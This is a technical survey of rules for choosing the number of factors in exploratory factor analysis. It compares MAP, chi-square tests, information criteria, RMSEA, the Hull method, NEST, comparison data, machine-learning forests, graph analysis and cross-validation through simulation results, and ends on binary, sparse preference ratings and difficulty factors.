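O'Connor (2000), in *SPSS and SAS programs for determining the number of components*, explains that MAP keeps components as long as the correlation matrix contains proportionately more systematic than unsystematic variance. It is meant to give a good approximation, so it may miss some weak factors. It works only with components. Velicer points out that with maximum-likelihood factors the average squared partial correlation never rises, so the analyst would keep $p-1$ factors.

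### The sequential chi-square test

To test a factor model directly, the analyst estimates the loadings and unique variances by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. For normally distributed ratings, these values minimize the discrepancy between the observed correlation matrix $R$ and the matrix $\hat\Sigma$ that the fitted model implies:

$$F=\ln|\hat\Sigma|-\ln|R|+\operatorname{tr}(R\hat\Sigma^{-1})-p.$$

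$F$ is zero when the two matrices are equal and grows as they diverge. If $m$ factors are enough, $(n-1)F$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $[(p-m)^2-(p+m)]/2$ degrees of freedom. *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules* (Caron, 2025) describes a procedure that starts with zero factors, adds one each time the chi-square test is significant, and stops at the first nonsignificant result.

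At φ = 0.8, the best one-factor model of the twelve ratings has a population $F$ of 0.30, the best two-factor model about 0.16, and the three-factor model 0. With 2,000 answers, the test statistic should be near 650 for one factor, 360 for two and 33 for three. The critical values at the 5 percent level are 72, 59 and 47, so the test typically stops at three. A second eigenvalue of 0.90 doesn't make the test stop too early, because the test has no cutoff at 1.

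The test is meant to find the true number of factors, including minor ones, which causes problems in large datasets. Suppose minor factors leave the three-factor model with an $F$ of 0.01. This adds 2 to the test statistic with 200 answers but 1,000 with 100,000 answers, so the analyst would have to keep adding factors to explain trivial correlations.

*Risky Business* describes a variant that tests whether adding a second factor significantly improves the fit. Analysts often overrule such tests. *A measurement invariance analysis of selected Opioid Overdose Knowledge Scale (OOKS) items* ran these comparisons on models with up to six factors, and each extra factor improved the fit. The paper kept three factors, partly because one factor in the four-factor model had only two questions with loadings above 0.50.

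Sometimes fitting fails because the best estimate attributes more than 100 percent of a rating's variance to the factors. Statisticians call this a Heywood case. In 1967 Karl Jöreskog proposed removing that rating and counting it as a factor of its own. Achim points out that if only two ratings share a factor, removing one makes the other look unique. Achim also tried stopping at the first Heywood case and accepting the current number of factors.

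### Information criteria and fit indices

Information criteria charge a price for every quantity the analyst estimates. In the general form that Preacher and colleagues give, the best number of factors is the one that minimizes

$$-2\ln L+a\,q,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, $q$ is the number of free parameters and $a$ is the price. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) sets $a=2$. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets $a=\ln n$, which is 5.3 for 200 rows and 7.6 for 2,000.

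For the twelve ratings, going from one factor to three adds 21 parameters. At φ = 0.8 with 200 rows, it lowers the first term by about 80. AIC's penalty for the extra parameters is 42, so AIC selects three factors. BIC's penalty is 111, so BIC selects one. With 2,000 rows, the first term falls by about 620 and BIC's penalty is only 160, so both select three.

AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict a second sample of the same size. Critics object that it keeps more factors as the sample grows, even though the true number of factors can't depend on the sample size. Preacher and colleagues reply that this is reasonable when the aim is to predict new data. BIC approximates how probable each model is given the data, so using it is closer to searching for the true model.

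Fit indices measure how wrong a model is without testing whether it is exactly right. The most common is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA):

$$\text{RMSEA}=\sqrt{\max\left(\frac{F}{df}-\frac{1}{n-1},\,0\right)}.$$

Dividing by the degrees of freedom, $df$, penalizes unnecessary factors, and subtracting $1/(n-1)$ allows for misfit due to chance. The analyst keeps the smallest number of factors that gives an RMSEA below 0.05. At φ = 0.8, the population values are 0.074 for one factor, about 0.06 for two and 0 for three, so the analyst keeps three. The minor factors that caused an $F$ of 0.01 would give the three-factor model an RMSEA of only 0.017, whatever the sample size. RMSEA therefore suits someone who wants a good approximation, although 0.05 is only a convention. Under a more lenient version of the rule, the analyst stops adding factors once the lower end of RMSEA's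 90 percent confidence interval is below 0.05.

The choice among these criteria can matter a lot. In Preacher and colleagues' analysis of the student values questionnaire, BIC gave three factors, RMSEA five and AIC eight. The lower end of the RMSEA interval was 0.051 for three factors and 0.044 for four, so a strict reading gives four, though Preacher and colleagues took it as support for three. The AIC evidence for eight was weak, because the models with six to nine factors all scored within seven points of each other, while the three-factor model scored 86 points worse than the best.

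### The Hull method

The Hull method, which Lorenzo-Seva, Timmerman and Kiers published in 2011, looks for an elbow in a plot of model fit. Software documentation by Navarro-Gonzalez and Lorenzo-Seva outlines the procedure, which amounts to the following:

1. Fit models with zero factors, one factor, and so on up to a maximum.
2. Plot each model's fit against its number of free parameters.
3. Discard any model that lies below the line between a simpler model and a more complex one. The remaining points form the upper edge of the plot's convex hull.
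4. For each remaining model, divide the gain in fit per parameter on the way to it by the gain per parameter on the way to the next. Keep the model with the largest ratio.

One possible measure of fit is the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 for a model with no factors to 1 for a perfect fit. At φ = 0.8 it is 0.934 for one factor, 0.965 for two and 1 for three. The value for two factors falls just below the line joining the values for one and three, so the analyst discards the two-factor model. In the population a fourth factor adds nothing, so the ratio for three is infinite. But in a sample a fourth factor can improve the fit slightly by chance, and the method may then select one factor, which has a ratio of about 25. That would be consistent with the method's aim of counting the major factors.

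The maximum in step 1 also limits how many factors the Hull method can find. According to *HULL*, the manual page of one package, the maximum is one more than the number of factors suggested by parallel analysis or the analyst's theory, whichever is larger. If the component version of parallel analysis finds one factor in the twelve ratings, and the analyst has no theory, the search ends at two, so the Hull method can't find three. The package avoids this by using a common-factor version of parallel analysis by default.

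### Simulating data that contain the factors already found

The natural answer to Harshman and Reddon's objection to parallel analysis is to simulate data that contain one factor, then two, and so on. The next eigenvalue sufficiency test (NEST), which Achim introduced, does this. Brandenburg (2024), in *Factor retention in ordered categorical variables*, sets out the steps:

1. Start with $k=0$.
2. Fit a $k$-factor model to the real correlation matrix.
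3. Simulate many tables from that model, with the same numbers of rows and columns as the real one. Achim used 500.
4. Compare the real eigenvalue in place $k+1$ with the simulated eigenvalues in the same place. If it ranks among the top 5 percent, increase $k$ by one and return to step 2. Otherwise stop and keep $k$ factors.

With $k=0$, NEST is ordinary parallel analysis with Glorfeld's percentile, so the two methods differ only from the second factor onward. For the twelve ratings at φ = 0.8 with 2,000 rows, a fitted one-factor model has a first eigenvalue of 5.61 and eleven others of 0.58. In data simulated from that model, chance raises the second eigenvalue, but seldom above about 0.67. The second eigenvalue of the real data is about 0.90, so NEST adds a second factor, and it adds a third for the same reason. The three-factor model reproduces the real correlations, and its simulated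 fourth eigenvalues are as large as the real one, so NEST stops at three factors, unlike deflation.

Samuel Green and colleagues first published the idea in 2012 as revised parallel analysis. They follow the same steps as Achim, but they estimate each rating's shared variance once, from how well the other ratings predict that rating, and compare eigenvalues of matrices with those estimates on the diagonal. Achim re-estimates the shared variance until it stops changing and compares eigenvalues of the ordinary correlation matrix.

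Green and colleagues also tried simulating data from principal components, which Achim rejects. Components include variance unique to single ratings, so ratings simulated from them correlate too strongly. For the twelve ratings, a one-component model would have a first eigenvalue of 6.14 instead of 5.61, and the others would be 0.53 instead of 0.58, so a second factor would have a lower threshold to pass.

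Achim wants to find every dimension behind the correlations, even a factor that affects only two ratings, so that an analyst can knowingly discard the trivial ones. NEST is therefore meant to estimate the true number of factors, as the chi-square test is, and in very large datasets it will presumably also detect factors too minor to be useful. Caron warns that infinitely many correlation matrices have the same eigenvalues and most of them have no meaningful factor structure, but all methods that use eigenvalues return a number anyway.

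John Ruscio and Brendan Roche's comparison data method, also from 2012, uses the whole list of eigenvalues. For each $k$, it simulates 500 tables from a $k$-factor model, giving each variable the same distribution of scores as in the real data. It computes the root mean square difference between each simulated list of eigenvalues and the real list. For the twelve ratings at φ = 0.8, this difference would be 0.145 for one factor and zero for three without sampling error, which increases both. A rank test compares the 500 differences for $k$ factors with the 500 for $k+1$, and the analyst stops at $k$ when the extra factor brings no significant improvement.

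Ruscio and Roche set the significance level at 0.30, which in their simulations balanced the risks of keeping too many and too few factors. Achim notes that this threshold may not suit other kinds of data, and that waiting for the differences to level off favors a simple model over a complete one. So although Ruscio and Roche tuned the method to recover known factors, it behaves more like a search for a good approximation.

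### Learning a rule from simulated data

All these procedures depend on a statistic that somebody designed. Goretzko (2020), in *Factor Retention Revised*, instead trained a machine-learning model, an ensemble of decision trees called the Factor Forest, to predict the number of factors. Goretzko trained it on 500,000 simulated datasets with a known number of factors, from one to eight. The datasets had 4 to 80 variables and 200 to 1,000 rows, and varied in their loadings and the correlations between factors. The model's inputs were 181 features of each dataset, mostly eigenvalues and other summaries of its correlation matrix. A later version also uses the estimates from parallel analysis, comparison data and the empirical Kaiser criterion.

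The Factor Forest gives a probability for each number of factors, so an analyst can see when three and four are almost equally plausible. It is designed to estimate the true number, but its estimates depend on the simulations it was trained on. It can't return nine factors, and a table of 100,000 rated answers is far outside its training range. Goretzko trained a separate version for ratings with four to seven response categories.

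The comparison data forest, which Goretzko and Ruscio published in 2024, addresses part of this problem. The method simulates comparison data with different numbers of factors, matching the dataset's number of rows and distributions of scores, and trains a new forest on them. The analyst still has to choose the range of factor numbers and the kinds of loadings to simulate.

### Exploratory graph analysis

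Exploratory graph analysis, which Hudson Golino and Sacha Epskamp proposed in 2017, draws a network with a node for each rating. The weight of a link is the partial correlation between two ratings after adjusting for all the other ratings. (MAP's partial correlations adjust for components instead.) In the usual version, a penalty sets the weakest links to zero, and an algorithm then divides the nodes into groups with strong internal links. The number of groups is the number of dimensions.

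This can separate factors that correlate strongly. At φ = 0.8, two of the twelve ratings correlate at 0.49 if they belong to the same group and 0.39 if they don't. Given the other ten ratings, their partial correlations are 0.17 and 0.05, which makes the three groups easier to distinguish.

But the method counts groups of ratings, and groups match factors only if each rating depends mainly on one factor. A rating of clarity might depend on both style and substance, but the algorithm would still put it in one group. In *Validierung und Weiterentwicklung neuer Methoden zur Bestimmung der Faktorenzahl in explorativen Faktorenanalysen*, Brandenburg (2022) concludes that exploratory graph analysis makes more restrictive assumptions about the structure than NEST, and that NEST is better suited to exploratory work.

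### Cross-validated prediction

Cross-validation measures prediction directly. It fits each model to part of the data table, predicts the rest, and keeps the number of factors with the smallest error. The table can be split in more than one way.

*Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2024) introduces a method that holds out rows. The correlation matrix implied by a $k$-factor model determines the best weights for predicting each variable from the others, so the analyst can fit the model to nine tenths of the rows and test those weights on the remaining tenth. Haslbeck's worked example in *Selecting the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* applies the method to 301 people's scores on 19 cognitive tests, comparing models with one to ten factors and repeating the procedure ten times. Prediction error was smallest with four factors, as Haslbeck expected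 from earlier analyses.

Extra factors may improve these predictions only slightly. At φ = 0.8, even with unlimited data, predicting one of the twelve ratings from the other eleven leaves an error variance of 0.628 with the best one-factor model and 0.599 with the true three-factor model. An analyst who cares only about prediction might reasonably use the one-factor model, even though it leaves out two real factors.

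Holding out rows is awkward when most of the table is empty, for example because each person has judged only a few of the comparisons. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) holds out individual cells instead. It divides the recorded responses at random into five sets and predicts each set from the other four. The error for $K$ factors is the sum, over all held-out responses $y_{ij}$, of

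$$\left(y_{ij}-f(d_j+a_j'\theta_i)\right)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ holds person $i$'s scores on the $K$ factors, $a_j$ holds the loadings of question $j$, $d_j$ reflects how often people answer yes to it, and $f$ turns the sum into a probability.

Cross-validation can favor models with many factors if a held-out rating helps to estimate its own row's factor scores, because extra factors then make that rating easier to "predict". In *Double Cross Validation for the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, Zeng, Xia and Zhang (2019) write that most cross-validation methods tend to overfit. They split the table twice, first by rows and then by variables, so that each prediction uses loadings from other rows and factor scores from other variables. They prove that this finds the true number of factors when there are enough rows and variables, which ordinary cross-validation doesn't guarantee.

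### Inputs, standards, costs and assumptions

The computing requirements below are for one dataset. Every method that fits a factor model also assumes that the ratings depend on the factors either linearly or through a known function such as $f$.

| Rule | Input | Comparison standard | Cost | Built-in assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum average partial | Correlation matrix | Average squared partial correlation with other numbers of components | One set of components | Each factor affects several ratings |
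| Sequential chi-square test | Correlation matrix, number of rows | Perfect fit, apart from chance | One fit per number of factors | Normal data, no minor factors |
| AIC and BIC | Likelihood, number of parameters; for BIC also rows | Other models, after a penalty | One fit per number of factors | The likelihood is right and the penalty suits the purpose |
| RMSEA | Discrepancy $F$, degrees of freedom, number of rows | A fixed cutoff, usually 0.05 | One fit per number of factors | The same cutoff suits every dataset |
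| Hull method | Fit index, degrees of freedom | Simpler and more complex models | One fit per number of factors, plus parallel analysis | Fit has a clear elbow below the maximum |
| Revised parallel analysis | Eigenvalues after estimating shared variance | The next eigenvalue in data with $k$ factors | Hundreds of simulated tables per step | One regression estimates shared variance well enough |
| NEST | Eigenvalues of the correlation matrix | The next eigenvalue in data with $k$ factors | Hundreds of simulated tables per step | The simulated data resemble the real data in other respects |
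| Comparison data | All eigenvalues, distributions of scores | Match to the real eigenvalues with one more factor | 500 simulated tables per step | A significance level of 0.30 suits the data |
| Factor Forest | 181 features of the data | Patterns learned from 500,000 simulated datasets | Little to use, a lot to train | The data resemble the training data |
| Comparison data forest | Features of the data, distributions of scores | Patterns learned from matched simulations | New simulations and training each time | The simulations include the right kind of structure |
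| Exploratory graph analysis | Partial correlations | Links within groups against links between them | One network, estimated at several penalties | Each rating belongs mainly to one group |
| Cross-validation | Individual scores | Prediction error with other numbers of factors | Up to 1,000 fits in Haslbeck's example | Held-out data are independent of the data used for fitting |

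## Which rules keep too many factors, and which too few?

In most simulation studies, the Kaiser rule keeps too many factors and MAP keeps too few. Parallel analysis is usually among the most accurate rules, but the direction of its errors depends on the version and the data. The chi-square test and AIC do well when the simulated data fit the factor model exactly, but can be very inaccurate when the data don't.

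### Ten rules on the same samples

William Zwick and Wayne Velicer's 1986 study, which many later studies build on, compared parallel analysis, MAP, the scree test, the Kaiser rule and a chi-square test. According to *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors* (Pearson, Mundfrom and Piccone, 2013), it used ten samples from each of 48 populations, which differed in the number of factors, the number of variables, the size of the loadings and the complexity of the pattern. Parallel analysis did best. MAP was accurate when each factor had many variables, but kept too few components when each had only a few. Dobriban reports that parallel analysis and its variants again came first in a 2005 comparison of twenty methods.

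Zwick and Velicer used 480 samples, while Pearson and colleagues used 216,000 in their first study, 1,000 for each of 216 conditions. Those samples had one to six factors, four to twelve variables per factor, 200 or 500 rows, and stronger or weaker loadings. The factors were uncorrelated, and many variables loaded on more than one factor. In a second study, each variable loaded on a single factor, and the factors correlated at either 0 or 0.4. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each rule kept the right number of factors, too few or too many.

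| Rule | Study 1: right | Too few | Too many | Study 2: right | Too few | Too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | 78.6 | 4.1 | 17.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 56.3 |
| Parallel analysis, components | 80.6 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Parallel analysis, common factors | 94.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| MAP | 90.9 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 78.6 | 21.3 | 0.2 |
| Chi-square test | 92.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 90.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
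| AIC | 85.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 | 86.9 | 0.7 | 12.4 |
| BIC | 93.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 15.1 | 0.0 |

The component version of parallel analysis did much better in the second study, even though some of those datasets had correlated factors. The cleaner loadings apparently made the factors easier to find. BIC fell from second place among the ten rules to fifth. So the ranking can change a lot even when the same people test the same rules at the same sample sizes.

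Pearson and colleagues also tested an automated scree test, which kept too many factors in a third of the first study's samples and, in the worst case, 64 too many. Judging the plot by eye leads to less extreme errors but is still unreliable. In *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches*, most scree plots from datasets with 200 rows and four factors led to the right answer, but the answers varied widely because many plots were ambiguous.

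### Why the Kaiser rule counts noise

In the twelve ratings from earlier, the eigenvalues that contain only unique variance are all 0.51 in the population. In a sample, chance raises the largest of them to about

$$0.51\left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2.$$

With 200 rows, the largest noise eigenvalue is 0.79, so the Kaiser rule ignores it. If we keep the loadings at 0.7 but add ratings for each factor, this eigenvalue reaches 1 at about 32 ratings in total, and the rule starts to count noise as factors. With 2,000 rows, this takes about 320 ratings. Weaker loadings leave more unique variance, so the problem starts with fewer ratings.

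Pearson and colleagues simulated data with six factors, twelve variables per factor, 200 rows and weaker loadings. The Kaiser rule kept 13 factors on average in their first study and 21 in their second. With 500 rows, the averages fell to about 9 and 17.

The rule can also keep too few factors. In the first study, when six factors had only four variables each, it missed more than half a factor on average, even with strong loadings, because some real factors had eigenvalues below 1. Analysts sometimes apply the same cutoff to a matrix with shared variances on the diagonal, which lowers all the eigenvalues. In *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches*, the rule tended to keep too few factors when used this way.

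*Impact of different conditions on accuracy of five rules* also ranks the Kaiser rule last, based on 138,000 simulations over 690 combinations of conditions. The Kaiser rule is still the most popular. Goretzko reviewed about 300 factor analyses from psychology and found that 56 percent used it and 42 percent used parallel analysis. About one in ten used the Kaiser rule alone.

### Why parallel analysis and MAP miss factors

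Parallel analysis can miss correlated factors because a large first eigenvalue leaves less variance for the later ones, especially when each factor has few variables. When loadings are 0.5 and factors correlate at 0.4, each factor eigenvalue after the first is 1.35 with four variables per factor and 2.55 with twelve. With six four-variable factors and 200 rows of data, the first six thresholds, which come from random data of the same size, fall from about 1.7 to 1.3. Sampling error also raises some of the real data's eigenvalues, so some of the six factors will pass, but the analyst can't count on finding them all.

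In their second study, Pearson and colleagues tested six factors with strong loadings, four variables each and 200 rows. Component parallel analysis made no errors when the factors were uncorrelated, but missed 0.4 factors on average when they correlated at 0.4. The common-factor version of parallel analysis found practically all of them in both cases. MAP missed 0.2 factors on average when they were uncorrelated and 1.1 when they were correlated. With weaker loadings, MAP missed an average of 4.7 of the six correlated factors, even with 500 rows.

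Errors were more severe in a simulation based on a real intelligence test. Bollmann and colleagues generated samples using the loadings of the test's nine subtests, three for each of three factors, and the correlations between the factors, which were 0.66, 0.49 and 0.43. Component parallel analysis found three factors in 4 percent of samples, and the common-factor version did so in 93 percent. When they set the correlations between factors to zero, the component version was right in 100 percent of samples and the common-factor version in 99 percent.

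MAP was right in only 6 percent of samples, even with uncorrelated factors. Each factor had only three subtests, which makes the negative correlations that count against the right answer stronger than in the twelve ratings (−1/2 instead of −1/3, if the loadings are equal).

In *Determining the Number of Principal Components*, Eaton (1991) compared parallel analysis with MAP and found that the size of the loadings and the number of variables per component affected accuracy most. Sample size had a less consistent effect. Someone designing a rating form may therefore gain more from adding another good question about each quality than from collecting more rated answers.

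Studies disagree about whether parallel analysis tends to keep too many factors or too few. Dobriban and Owen report that about 65 percent of its errors in Zwick and Velicer's study were overestimates, while the component version in Pearson and colleagues' first study never kept too many. One likely reason is that Pearson and colleagues used the 95th percentile as the threshold, which is stricter than Horn's average and so misses more real factors. According to Caron, both Auerswald and Moshagen (2019) and Lim and Jahng (2019) found that the average worked better overall.

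The software may matter too. Goretzko used a common-factor version from a popular package, which was right in only 77 percent of datasets with one factor, presumably because it found extra factors. Pearson and colleagues' common-factor version made almost no errors when there was one factor. Goretzko warns against generalizing from one implementation to others.

### Factors too weak to find

Caron compared five rules on 24 variables: NEST, parallel analysis with the average as its threshold, the chi-square test, the Hull method and the empirical Kaiser criterion. The data had one to eight factors, loadings from 0.4 to 0.8, correlations between factors from 0 to 0.3, and 120, 240 or 480 rows. This made 360 scenarios, with 1,000 samples each.

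With one or two factors, NEST, parallel analysis and the empirical Kaiser criterion were right nearly every time. The chi-square test and the Hull method were right about 80 percent of the time, with the chi-square test tending to keep too many factors and the Hull method too few. With six or eight factors, all five rules tended to keep too few, and NEST and parallel analysis were the most accurate. The empirical Kaiser criterion did poorly there because sampling error often pushed the eigenvalues of real factors close to its minimum of 1 or below it.

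Some of these factors were close to impossible to find. When eight uncorrelated factors have three variables each and all loadings are 0.4, their population eigenvalues are 1.32. Fan, Guo and Zheng derived a limit below which no rule based on sample eigenvalues is reliable in general. For 24 variables, the limit is 1.45 with 120 rows, about 1.32 with 240 and 1.22 with 480. These values are approximate because the theory describes large tables, but the falling limit is why more data helped most in the hardest scenarios. In this case, parallel analysis sometimes did better than NEST, which used the stricter 95th percentile.

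Caron's result for the chi-square test is surprising, since a test at the 5 percent level should keep too many factors in only about 5 percent of samples. Pearson and colleagues did find a rate of about 5 percent, but they used Bartlett's correction for small samples. Caron's description doesn't mention this correction, which may explain the difference.

### Large samples and small disturbances

If the factor model is exactly true, a larger sample doesn't make the chi-square test less reliable. In Pearson and colleagues' simulations, its error rate was about the same with 200 rows as with 500. But if there are also minor factors, the test rejects every model simple enough to be useful once there are enough rows. In the earlier example, where minor factors leave the three-factor model of the twelve ratings with an $F$ of 0.01, the test usually rejects that model beyond about 1,400 rows.

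AIC and BIC use the same likelihood, so the same misfit can lead both to keep too many factors. Bollmann and colleagues drew samples from their large dataset for a personality test designed to measure five factors. As the samples grew from 100 to 1,000 people, the average number of factors kept rose from 5.4 to 11.3 with AIC and from 4.2 to 8.4 with BIC.

The table shows the percentage of samples in which each rule found five factors in their simulations of this test, with and without the small leftover correlations described earlier.

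| Rule | Exact model | With leftover correlations |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 99 | 91 |
| Parallel analysis, common factors | 96 | 93 |
| Parallel analysis, components | 92 | 92 |
| AIC | 99 | 14 |
| BIC | 83 | 44 |

Parallel analysis is robust here because the leftover correlations mostly affect small eigenvalues, which stay below its thresholds. In a large enough sample, any misfit outweighs both AIC's penalty, which is fixed, and BIC's, which grows too slowly.

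Still, Bollmann and colleagues got the leftover correlations by fitting five factors to real data, then counted five as the right answer. If some of those correlations come from real but narrow traits, then some of AIC's extra factors are errors only for someone who wants just the five broad traits.

A fit index can approximate the underlying structure better than AIC or BIC. Goretzko reports that in Preacher and colleagues' simulations, the lower end of the RMSEA confidence interval did this best, while AIC and BIC were far less accurate, especially in large samples.

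### Are simulated data too clean?

Bollmann and colleagues object that most simulation studies use factor models that fit perfectly, and their own results for AIC support them.

*Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* simulates data with three major factors and 200 minor ones, using 20 variables, 100 or 1,000 rows, and major factors that correlate at 0 or 0.5. The accuracies below come from a regression fitted to the results, so they are smoother than raw counts. When the major factors explained 60 to 80 percent of each variable's variance, parallel analysis kept the right number of factors 90 to 98 percent of the time. When they explained 20 to 40 percent, it was right only 2 to 11 percent of the time and kept about two or three factors too many.

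Parallel analysis made the opposite error in most other simulations. However, the study's description suggests that in the second case the minor factors explained about as much variance as the major ones, so some of them were probably strong enough that an analyst would want to know about them.

Revised parallel analysis, which simulates data containing the factors already found, became less accurate with more data. When the major factors were strong, its accuracy fell from about 94 percent at 100 rows to about 53 percent at 1,000. Its comparison data contain no minor factors, so with a large enough sample it counts the minor factors in the real data. The study also used components to simulate the comparison data, which sets the threshold for later factors too low. NEST avoids this low threshold, but its comparison data also lack minor factors. Caron's simulations had no minor factors, so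 they don't show how much these would reduce NEST's accuracy.

Exploratory graph analysis was the most accurate rule overall. It was right 96 to 99 percent of the time with strong major factors and 30 to 67 percent with weak ones. But every variable in the study depended on only one major factor, the structure that exploratory graph analysis assumes. Caron cites a comparison by Brandenburg and Papenberg in which NEST had a clear advantage over exploratory graph analysis.

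Simulated data can also be unrealistically difficult. Real variables often have many small loadings on factors other than their main one, but simulations commonly give each variable one large extra loading instead. Bollmann and colleagues tried both patterns, with the same total amount of extra loading. Component parallel analysis was right 92 percent of the time with the realistic pattern and 76 percent with the artificial one.

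### Why no rule wins everywhere

A weak but important factor can have the same eigenvalue as a strong but unimportant one. In the twelve ratings with φ = 0.8, the factor we want to keep has an eigenvalue of 0.90. Any threshold low enough to keep it would also keep a minor factor with the same eigenvalue. The empirical Kaiser criterion had this problem when used without its minimum threshold of 1. More data can separate factors from noise, but it can't determine which factors are important.

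Even without minor factors, the best rule depends on how many factors there are. Goretzko tested rules in 3,204 conditions, with 500 samples for each. The samples had 250 to 1,000 rows, four to seven variables per factor and correlations between factors of up to 0.5. The table shows the percentage of samples in which each rule found the correct number of factors.

| True number of factors | Kaiser | Parallel analysis | Comparison data | Empirical Kaiser | Factor Forest |
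|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 77 | 86 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 96 | 96 |
| 4 | 64 | 86 | 80 | 83 | 91 |
| 6 | 52 | 77 | 69 | 75 | 85 |

Goretzko trained the Factor Forest on simulated data much like these test data, so its lead may not carry over to other data. New rules often do well in their inventors' simulations. In such studies, the comparison data method beat parallel analysis when there were fewer than five factors, and the empirical Kaiser criterion beat it when factors were correlated. The Hull method beat parallel analysis when each factor had about twenty variables, but parallel analysis did as well or better with fewer variables. *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* reports that its own rule, which minimizes prediction error, slightly outperformed parallel analysis, AIC, BIC, RMSEA and exploratory graph analysis. It also reports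 that, among the best rules, this one was the most robust across kinds of factor model.

Reviewers have therefore stopped looking for one method that is best in every case. *How Many Factors to Retain in Exploratory Factor Analysis* gives guidance on when to use each method. *Evaluating Factor Retention in Large Factor Analysis Models* (2026) compares 15 methods and describes the choice as especially challenging for large models.

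### Does combining rules help?

Auerswald and Moshagen compared rules on data with 4 to 60 variables, 100 to 1,000 rows and one to five factors. They concluded that no rule was best throughout and that analysts should combine parallel analysis with a newer method, such as comparison data, the Hull method or the empirical Kaiser criterion, according to the summary in *Factor Retention Using Machine Learning With Ordinal Data* (Goretzko and Bühner, 2022).

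Agreement between two rules is strong evidence if they seldom make the same mistake. Pearson and colleagues don't report how often pairs of rules agreed, but the rules' error rates limit how often they could have. In the first study, component parallel analysis never kept too many factors, and AIC kept too few in only 0.5 percent of samples. So if both gave the same number, it couldn't be too high and was very rarely too low. Since the two rules were right in 80.6 and 85.1 percent of samples, both must have been right in at least 65.8 percent, and they can have agreed in at most 81.1 percent. Even in the worst case, they were right more than 99 percent of the time when they agreed. The same calculation for the second study also gives more than 99 percent, with agreement in 83 to 88 percent of samples.

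Even when parallel analysis and AIC disagree, their counts help narrow down the number of factors. In at least 99.5 percent of the first study's samples, the true number was in the range from the parallel analysis count to the AIC count.

Combining two rules that err in the same direction may not help. Component parallel analysis and MAP both tend to keep too few factors, and both do so when factors have few variables. In the first study, they could have agreed on a wrong number in as many as 9 percent of samples. In that case, the answers they agreed on would have been right 90 percent of the time, slightly less often than MAP alone.

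These limits apply only to data like those in the simulations. If there are strong minor factors, both parallel analysis and AIC can keep too many, so they may overestimate the number even when they agree. On Bollmann and colleagues' full personality dataset, component parallel analysis found 5 factors and AIC found 29, a range too wide to be useful. On the intelligence test, AIC, BIC and common-factor parallel analysis all found four factors, but the test's designers intended three.

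Rules can disagree widely on other real data. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) analysed a very large set of measurements of computer programs. Parallel analysis suggested 21 factors, the Kaiser rule 5, the scree plot anything from 2 to 7, and theory 6. If the paper used the common-factor version of parallel analysis, a high count is expected, because that version's thresholds shrink towards zero in a large sample.

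In more than half of the analyses that Goretzko reviewed, the researchers used more than one rule, most often including the Kaiser rule or the scree test. Goretzko also combined rules using a machine-learning model called the Factor Forest. When the model used only features of the data, it found the correct number of factors in 92.9 percent of test samples. A later version, which also uses the results of three other rules, reached 99.3 percent on data it wasn't trained on. But Goretzko tuned the model's settings at the same time, and the two percentages may come from different test data, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from combining the rules.

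### Errors by rule

| Rule | Usual error | When it happens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | Too many | Many variables, few rows, weak loadings | Pearson and colleagues |
| Automated scree test | Too many | Many variables | Pearson and colleagues |
| Parallel analysis, components | Too few | Correlated factors with few variables each | Bollmann and colleagues |
| Parallel analysis, components | Too many | Weak major factors with many minor ones | *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* |
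| Parallel analysis, common factors | Too few | Many factors with few variables each | Pearson and colleagues |
| Revised parallel analysis, components | Too many | Minor factors and many rows | *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* |
| NEST | Too few | Weak loadings and few rows | Caron |
| Empirical Kaiser criterion | Too few | Many weak factors, with eigenvalues near 1 | Caron |
| Hull method | Too few | Two or more factors, and worse with six or eight | Caron |
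| MAP | Too few | Few variables per factor, especially if factors correlate | Pearson and colleagues |
| Chi-square test | Too many | Large samples, if the model isn't exactly true | Pearson and colleagues, citing earlier studies |
| AIC | Too many | Small leftover correlations and many rows | Bollmann and colleagues |
| BIC | Too few | Correlated factors, few variables per factor, few rows | Pearson and colleagues |
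| BIC | Too many | Small leftover correlations and many rows | Bollmann and colleagues |
| Exploratory graph analysis | Slightly too many | Weak loadings and few rows | *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* |

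## What changes when feedback is binary, sparse and clustered?

Most of the simulations so far used continuous scores, complete tables and independent rows. Preference data usually have none of these. An annotator picks one of two answers, sees a tiny share of the dataset, and contributes many rows. Researchers have simulated yes-or-no data and moderate amounts of missing data. For much sparser data and for many rows from the same annotator, we can at least work out mathematically whether the count of dimensions is likely to be too high or too low.

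### Difficulty factors

Suppose annotators ask two yes-or-no questions about each of 100 answers: "Is anything in it correct?" and "Is everything in it correct?" Both questions depend on a single quality, correctness. Ninety answers get a yes on the easy question, and the best ten of those also get a yes on the hard one.

| | Everything correct | Something wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Something correct | 10 | 80 |
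| Nothing correct | 0 | 10 |

The two questions correlate at only 0.11, even though one quality fully determines both. If we add a second easy question that passes the same answers as the first, and a second hard question that does the same, questions of equal difficulty correlate at 1, while an easy and a hard question still correlate at 0.11. The four eigenvalues are 2.22, 1.78, 0 and 0, so the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis both give two factors. Psychologists call these difficulty factors, because they group questions by how many answers pass, whatever the questions measure.

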